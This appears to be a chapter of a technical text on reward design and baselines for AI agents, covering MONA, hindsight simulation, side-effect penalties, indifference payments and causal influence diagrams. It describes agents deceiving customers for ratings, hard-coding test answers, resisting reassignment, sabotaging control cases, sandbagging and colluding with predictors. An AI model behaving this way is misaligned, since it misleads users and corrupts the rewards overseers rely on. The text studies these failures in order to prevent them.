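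MONA doesn't stop cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still hard-code the expected answer for each test. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval of its current action, as in deceptive inflation, but not to set up higher rewards for later actions. The agent also can't learn strategies that are good for reasons the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that top players first took for a blunder. They consider MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intend it for much more capable ones.

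### Simulated hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem comes from relying on the evaluator's foresight. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation is rating how they expect the purchase to turn out, so the assistant can improve the rating by raising the customer's hopes.

In the main experiment, a chatbot knows the features of three products and a customer does not. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying a product that lacks it has a value of −1, and buying nothing has a value of 0. Buying a suitable product has a value of 1 if it is the cheapest suitable one, and less if it costs more. A large language model played the customer and supplied the ratings.

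Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b on ratings given right after the conversation. Its average rating rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average true value of the customers' decisions fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

Their method, *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation* (RLHS), lets the simulated customer make a decision and learn whether the product meets the requirement before rating the chatbot. The average rating was only 0.41, but the true value rose to 0.18. The true value was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes less accurately. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes do little harm because the chatbot can't influence them, provided the simulator doesn't read the conversation when it works out what the product is really like. A fixed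 baseline is harmless for the same reason, since the agent can't influence it. Simulation also allows a developer to average over many possible outcomes, so using hindsight doesn't have to reintroduce the luck that expected-value scoring removes.

The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots based on a newer model, Llama-3-8b.

| Training | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | True value | Regret rate |
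|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome, so their immediate ratings would not have shown which one was misleading them. The researchers trained the model only on shopping, but it also gave false information less often on general tests. However, the main tasks all involved advice followed by a simple choice, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more complex simulations.

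### When to use foresight and when to use hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues reply that the flattery RLHS prevents is a single-step problem, which MONA doesn't claim to solve. They warn that feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step cheating, as in their loan experiment. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it is safer to keep outcomes out of the reward and use other methods against single-step cheating.

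The experiments are consistent with each other because they differ in what the evaluator can judge. In the shop, only the chatbot knew the products' features, so the customer's expectations depended on its claims. But the outcome measured what the customer wanted, and it came from a product list that the chatbot couldn't change. In the loan task, the overseer could read the summary, but the measured outcome rewarded the use of nationality, which the designers wanted to prevent.

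| | The measured outcome is reliable | The agent can corrupt or exploit the measured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator can judge the action itself** | Foresight or hindsight | Foresight |
| **The evaluator depends on the agent's claims** | Hindsight | Neither |

The division isn't always clear. An overseer may be able to judge one line of code but not a thousand, so Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough to evaluate accurately. A simulated outcome may be reliable for choosing a television but not for a career decision whose effects take years to appear.

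Lang and colleagues mention, but do not analyze, a case that belongs in the last cell. An AI system manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing. The owner can't judge the investments in advance and learns the outcome only from the system, so neither foresight nor hindsight helps until someone else checks the accounts.

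## Counterfactual baselines and tests for manipulation

A *counterfactual baseline* is an estimate of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing or had followed some default policy. Subtracting it from the actual outcome leaves only what the agent changed, which is usually what a company wants to reward. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so someone has to define the counterfactual and estimate it, and an agent can exploit a mistake in either step.

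### Three versions of doing nothing

The main definitions come from research on *side effects*, the damage an agent does on the way to its goal because nobody thought to forbid it. A robot that has to carry a box across a room might knock over a vase, for example. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalized simulated agents for changing their surroundings. At each step, the agent's total reward was

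$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the action and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The function $d$ measures how far the two states differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers compared three baselines:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted.
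- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action.

The starting-state baseline makes an agent block changes it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it could get there just as fast without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. Under two of the three measures of difference, the agent took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. With either inaction baseline, it left the dish alone, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

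The inaction baseline can make an agent undo its own good results. In a second test, the belt carried a vase that would break at the end, and the agent earned 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an unbroken vase counts as a difference from the baseline at every later step. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each such step. In a 20-step attempt, an agent that rescues the vase at step 2 and leaves it safe loses about 18 points, while one that puts it back on the belt loses only a few. With five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back.

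Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for each change only once, so it has nothing to gain by reversing the change later. The vase stayed safe in every version. However, simply comparing the two states would miss delayed damage, because a vase that the agent puts on the belt is still whole one step later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulated both states forward with the agent doing nothing, so that the vase broke in one simulation but not the other.

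The stepwise baseline fails when doing nothing would be a disaster. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A default of following the road would solve this case, but defining a sensible default for every task is hard. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds that an agent should sometimes undo its changes. For example, a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. The paper suggests that comparing outcomes with inaction over a short window may be a reasonable compromise. The robot would then reverse its temporary changes but not its old ones, which other people may have relied on in their own decisions.

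These baselines have different effects when the agent earns a reward for exceeding them. With a starting-state baseline, the maintenance program from the first example gets credit for faults that the overnight update would have removed anyway. An inaction baseline removes this credit. It doesn't lead the program to undo its repairs, because a result better than the baseline now raises the reward.

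A stepwise baseline leads to the same total. Let $W_k$ be the final result if the agent acts for $k$ steps and then stops. Step $k$ earns $W_k-W_{k-1}$, so $n$ steps earn

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(W_k-W_{k-1}\big)=W_n-W_0$$

and $W_0$ is the result if the agent never acts. As in potential-based shaping, gains and losses cancel, so an agent that shuts down a server and restarts it gains nothing.

### Paying an agent to be indifferent

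Sometimes the agent's reward depends on an event that the agent can cause or prevent. Suppose the company may reassign a repair agent to other work. The agent expects to earn 10 more points in its present job and 4 in the new one, so it has a reason to prevent the move. If the company pays it 6 points when the move happens, both outcomes are worth 10 and the agent no longer gains by preventing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, analyze this and related methods. The compensating payment is

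$$C=V_{\text{old}}-V_{\text{new}}$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the most the agent could still expect under the old reward and $V_{\text{new}}$ is what it expects under the new one. If the new job is worth 12, the payment is −2, so the agent doesn't gain by provoking the move either.

Their main example is a robot at a concert. At the door, it sees whether each guest looks 18 or over and decides whether to give them an adult wristband. Half the guests are adults, and two-thirds of all guests look their age. Staff then check 1% of the guests, correct any mistakes and deduct a point from the robot for each one. Later, the robot works at the bar, where it earns a point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses one for serving a guest without. The robot could also check a guest's ID at the door, but it would lose a point for doing so.

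If the robot received only the door penalties, it would give wristbands to the guests who look like adults. With both rewards it gives one to everybody, because this earns 0.99 points per guest instead of 0.50. A compensating payment deducts what the robot can expect to earn from each guest at the bar, and the deduction comes before the robot starts serving. For a guest who looks too young, the average rewards are:

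| The robot's choice | Without the payment | With the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 0.987 | −0.007 |
| Refuse | 0 | −0.003 |

With the payment, the robot refuses. At the bar it still serves guests with wristbands, because the deduction is already in the past.

The compensation has to match the loss the agent itself expects, even if that expectation is wrong. If the company estimates that the repair agent will lose 8 points by being reassigned, but the agent expects to lose 6, the agent gains 2 by getting itself reassigned. If the company's estimate is 5, the agent loses 1 and resists the move. An agent that can influence the estimate can gain by raising it, for instance by exaggerating how well its present job is going.

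Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that an agent neither gains nor loses by deleting the payment rule, so it has no reason to keep the rule working. They suggest deducting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which should make the rule more stable.

Another approach is to make the reward depend on an event whose probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such an event *unriggable*. Whether a guest has a wristband is riggable, because the robot hands them out, but whether the guest *would* have one if the robot checked every ID depends only on the guest's age. If the robot's reward for serving drinks depends on this second fact, it gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. However, staff can no longer control the robot through the real wristbands. If they take one away from a drunken guest, the robot's reward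 for serving that guest stays the same.

The venue could instead count the robot's rewards only for the 1% of guests whom staff check. The robot can't influence which guests staff check, so it does best by acting as if they checked everyone. But if it has to learn from experience, it learns nothing from the other 99% of guests.

### A reward in an envelope

An agent may also have to find out what its reward is. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare three instructions that such an agent could receive:

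1. Maximize the reward that somebody wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
2. Maximize the reward that will be in this envelope an hour from now.
3. Maximize the reward that would have been in this envelope an hour from now if nobody had turned you on.

A company can compare an agent's results with a baseline it sealed last week, one its reviewers will choose next month after seeing the agent's work, or the one they would have chosen without the agent. If the reviewers choose later, the agent can influence their choice to make its reward easier to earn. It can read a sealed baseline but can't change it. The third baseline also protects the reward, because the agent's influence on the reviewers reveals nothing about what they would have chosen without it.

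Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent can discover it but not change it. A weaker condition, *unriggability*, requires only that the agent can't shift the reward on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns the point if the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

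Unriggability is enough for a full residual reward, since the average reward depends only on the average baseline. It isn't enough when the company rewards only positive residuals. Suppose an agent's results in two months are 0.4 and 0.6, and each month's baseline equals the result, so the agent earns nothing. If it can get the company to swap the two baselines, it earns 0.2 in the second month, although the average baseline is the same.

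The researchers also ran a small simulation in which a child chooses between becoming a banker, worth 10 points, and a doctor, worth 1. The correct career is whatever the mother would recommend. An ordinary agent treats both careers as equally likely to be correct until it asks a parent, then adopts the first parent's answer. A counterfactual agent's reward depends on what the mother would say if asked. Each step subtracts 0.1 points.

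| What the agent expects | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Walks to the mother for an answer it already knows: 9.5 | Becomes a banker at once: 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Avoids asking and becomes a banker: −0.1 | Becomes a doctor at once: 0.9 |
| Any combination of answers is equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

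The scores are averages under the correct reward. In the second row, the ordinary agent gives itself 4.9 points because its career is still undecided under its own rule.

A designer must settle a great deal in advance to make a process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can change while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) lists further drawbacks. A counterfactual agent may ignore a genuine correction from its users if they wouldn't have made it under the default policy. It may also pressure people to reveal what they would have wanted, and its calculations can require a lot of computing power.

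### Looking for a path through the baseline

The methods above all try to stop the agent's action from affecting its reward in some unwanted way. A *causal influence diagram* helps a designer find out whether such an effect is possible. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, set out the theory, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists later uses, including definitions of deception and manipulation by AI systems. To test a baseline:

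1. Draw a point for the agent's action, one for its reward, and one for everything in between, including the result and the baseline.
2. Draw an arrow from each point to every other point that it directly influences.
3. Look for a path along the arrows from the action through the baseline to the reward.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if its expected reward would change when its influence on that thing, and nothing else, changed. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive over $X$ exactly when it contains a path

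$$\text{action}\;\to\;\dots\;\to\;X\;\to\;\dots\;\to\;\text{reward}$$

The company wants a path from the agent's action to its payment through the result, since the agent should earn more by achieving more. Manipulation becomes possible when there is also a path through the baseline. Without that second path, the action can't change the average baseline, so subtracting the baseline leaves the agent's best choice unchanged, as proved earlier. At the Rumford mill, the second path ran from the generator's setting through the July meter readings and the baseline to the payment.

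One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the system may gain by making the user more emotional and therefore easier to predict.

Everitt and colleagues stress that a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing *may* influence another. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The diagrams for Rumford and for one delivery firm among ten both contain a path to the baseline, but Rumford could raise its baseline by tens of megawatts, while the delivery firm could hardly move the others' average. Most importantly, the designer has to know every arrow. A diagram of Ofgem's scheme for energy networks would have looked safe if it had left out the arrow from the companies' forecasts to Ofgem's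 own cost estimates.

The diagram should also show what the agent is trying to maximize. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive has no effect if it doesn't enter the agent's decision problem. For example, if a developer uses the running average of a model's past rewards as the baseline, a good answer raises the baseline for later answers, but the ordinary training objective doesn't include that effect.

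A designer can use the same idea to remove a path from the objective on purpose. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, score each action as if the variable that needs protection had the value it would have had under a default action. For a residual reward, this means

$$r=y(a)-b(\bar a)$$

where $a$ is the agent's action and $\bar a$ the default. For the Rumford mill, the baseline would have been the electricity it would have bought with its generator running as usual. COMA's baseline has a similar property, because it averages over the actions the agent might have taken.

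Such an agent has no incentive to influence the protected variable but may still do so by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for things that are easy to damage deliberately and hard to damage by accident. They also note that for effects more than one step ahead, the designer can't find the required value through experiments alone. The designer needs a causal model of the environment, and errors in that model cause errors in the baseline.

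### The test applied to each type of baseline

| Baseline | Path to the reward | Manipulation | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number, stored answers or an older model that no longer learns | None | None through the baseline | Keep it out of the agent's reach and replace it when it is out of date |
| Difficulty of the case, from records | Description → predicted result → reward | Making cases look harder | Use facts that others recorded before the work began |
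| Difficulty, when the agent picks its cases | Choice of case → baseline error → reward | Picking cases with baselines that are too low | Assign the cases, or judge the agent on a group it didn't choose |
| The agent's own past results | Earlier result → later baseline → later reward | Holding back | Use records from before the agent knew, or fix the baseline for a set time |
| Other agents' results | Harm to others, or choice of group → their average → reward | Sabotage or weak competitors | Isolate the agents and assign groups at random |
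| Average of the model's own answers | Answer's score → group average → advantage | None, because the effect only rescales the advantages | None needed for this path |
| The agent's own predictions | Learning → prediction → reward | Keeping expectations low, or forgetting and relearning | Keep the predictor and its learning rule outside the agent's control |
| Potential or chance of success before a step | Earlier step → starting level → later reward | Earning the same progress twice | Add up all gains and losses over the whole attempt |
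| The agent's forecast | Forecast → baseline → reward | Forecasting low | Use a proper scoring rule and a target that ignores the forecast |
| Estimate of luck in poker | Play → estimates used → corrected result, with an average effect of zero | Choosing the estimates after seeing the hands | Fix the estimates first |
| The team's result without the agent | Withheld help → result without the agent → reward | Becoming indispensable | Remove the agent from the start of the comparison |
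| The world without the agent | Action → data behind the estimate → baseline → reward | Making untouched cases go badly | Use a control group that the agent can't reach |

Most of these fixes set the baseline before the agent acts, have someone else make the prediction, or measure the baseline on cases the agent doesn't touch.

### Fixing the baseline in advance

An agent cannot manipulate a baseline that the company sets before the agent acts or learns how the baseline will be set. Setting such a baseline takes almost no effort, but it can become inaccurate when conditions change. Suppose the company expects the overnight update to remove 50 of 100 faults and fixes the maintenance program's baseline at 50 removed faults. If the supplier cancels the update and the program repairs 40 faults, its reward is −10, although it contributed 40 repairs. If the update removes 80 faults and the program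 repairs 5 more, its reward is 35, although it contributed only 5 repairs.

Like any baseline error, this doesn't harm the incentives of an agent with only one job, but an agent that can choose between jobs will look for jobs whose baselines have become too low. The errors also matter if the company uses the rewards to decide which agent to keep.

The company can reduce staleness by using a fixed formula for the baseline instead of a fixed number. The baseline could be 50 if the update arrives and 0 if it doesn't, for example. However, each fact in the formula may give the agent a new way to manipulate the baseline. If the program could repair all 100 faults by itself, it would earn 50 points when the update arrives and 100 when it doesn't, so it would gain 50 points by blocking the update. The formula should therefore depend only on facts that the agent can't influence, such as the weather,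 and the company has to think of the important ones in advance.

### An independent predictor

The company can keep its baseline up to date by asking a separate person or program to predict each result, and paying for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. But the baseline depends on which results the company uses to score the predictions. The repair agent in the earlier examples repairs 50% of hard faults, while the average agent repairs 30%. If the company scores the predictor on this agent's results, the best prediction for a hard fault is 0.5, so the agent's residual averages zero however skilled it is. When the agent improves, the prediction rises too, which brings back the ratchet effect.

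To get a prediction of 0.3, the company has to score the predictor on faults assigned to other agents. It could randomly give one hard fault in ten to an average agent and tell the predictor which ones only after it has made its predictions. The company would have to pay the predictor, and would lose an average of 0.2 repairs for every fault it reassigned this way.

The recommendation system needs a similar precaution. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, so that changing the user's opinions no longer raises its reward. But if the model learns from users whom earlier posts have already influenced, its predictions will include the effect of that influence. The researchers therefore suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the system showed the user only that post.

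A predictor can also collude with the agent by lowering its forecast. Suppose the company scores one fault in ten and deducts 50 times the squared error from the predictor's reward. If the predictor lowers its forecast from 0.3 to 0.1, it loses an average of $50\times0.1\times0.2^2=0.2$ points per fault. The agent gains 0.2 on nine faults out of ten, or 0.18 on average, which is less than the predictor loses. But if the predictor lowers its forecast only to 0.2, it loses 0.05 while the agent gains 0.09, which leaves 0.04 points per fault for the two to share.

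Doubling the deduction doesn't solve this, because if the predictor lowered its forecast by 0.05, it would lose 0.025 and the agent would gain 0.045. Proper scoring rules of this kind penalize small errors very lightly, while the agent gains in proportion to the error. The company therefore also needs to keep the predictor and the agent separate. If both are copies of one AI model, they might coordinate without communicating.

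### A randomized control group

The most direct way to estimate what would have happened without the agent is to keep some cases away from it. The company picks these cases at random, handles them as it would have without the agent, and uses their average result as the baseline. Random selection makes them similar on average to the cases the agent handles, even in ways that nobody recorded. Both groups are also subject to the same conditions, so the baseline stays current.

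Suppose there are 1,000 hard faults. The agent gets 900, and average agents handle the other 100 as a control group. The control group costs the company about 20 repairs, since this agent would have succeeded on 50 of those 100 faults instead of 30. The baseline is also noisy. With 100 faults and a success rate of 30%, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{100}}\approx0.046$$

The agent's advantage is 0.2 per fault, so an error of one standard deviation changes its total reward by almost a quarter. With 500 faults in each group, the standard error falls to 0.02, but the control group then results in 100 fewer repairs. The problem is harder for hospitals, which can't refuse patients a treatment that works just to measure how well it works.

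A small control group also gives the agent more incentive to sabotage control cases. If the agent makes one of the 100 control repairs fail, the baseline drops by 0.01. That drop applies to all 900 of the agent's own faults, so the agent gains 9 points, compared with at most 1 for an additional repair. In general, the gain is the number of the agent's cases divided by the number of control cases. With 500 cases in each group, it is 1 point.

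The control group can also become contaminated without any bad intent. In a study of Kenyan schools published in 2004, Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer found that treating some pupils for intestinal worms also reduced infections among untreated pupils at the same schools. Comparing treated and untreated pupils within one school would have understated the benefit. Similarly, if the repair agent improves code that all 1,000 faults depend on, the control group's results also rise, and the agent gets no credit for that improvement. This gives it an incentive to prefer repairs that help only its own cases. The company can avoid this by randomizing whole programs that share no code, but it will then have fewer independent units to compare and a noisier baseline.

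The agent may also try to change which cases count. If it drops its hardest faults after the random assignment, the two groups are no longer alike. The company should therefore count every fault it assigned to the agent, including those the agent never finished.

Even an untouched control group can become misleading over time. If the agent handles most of the hard faults for several years, those who repair the rest get less practice, and their success rate might fall from 30% to 20%. The control group then correctly shows what would happen if the agent stopped work tomorrow, but not what would have happened if the company had never used it. The agent's residual rises from 0.2 to 0.3, although it repairs no more faults than before.
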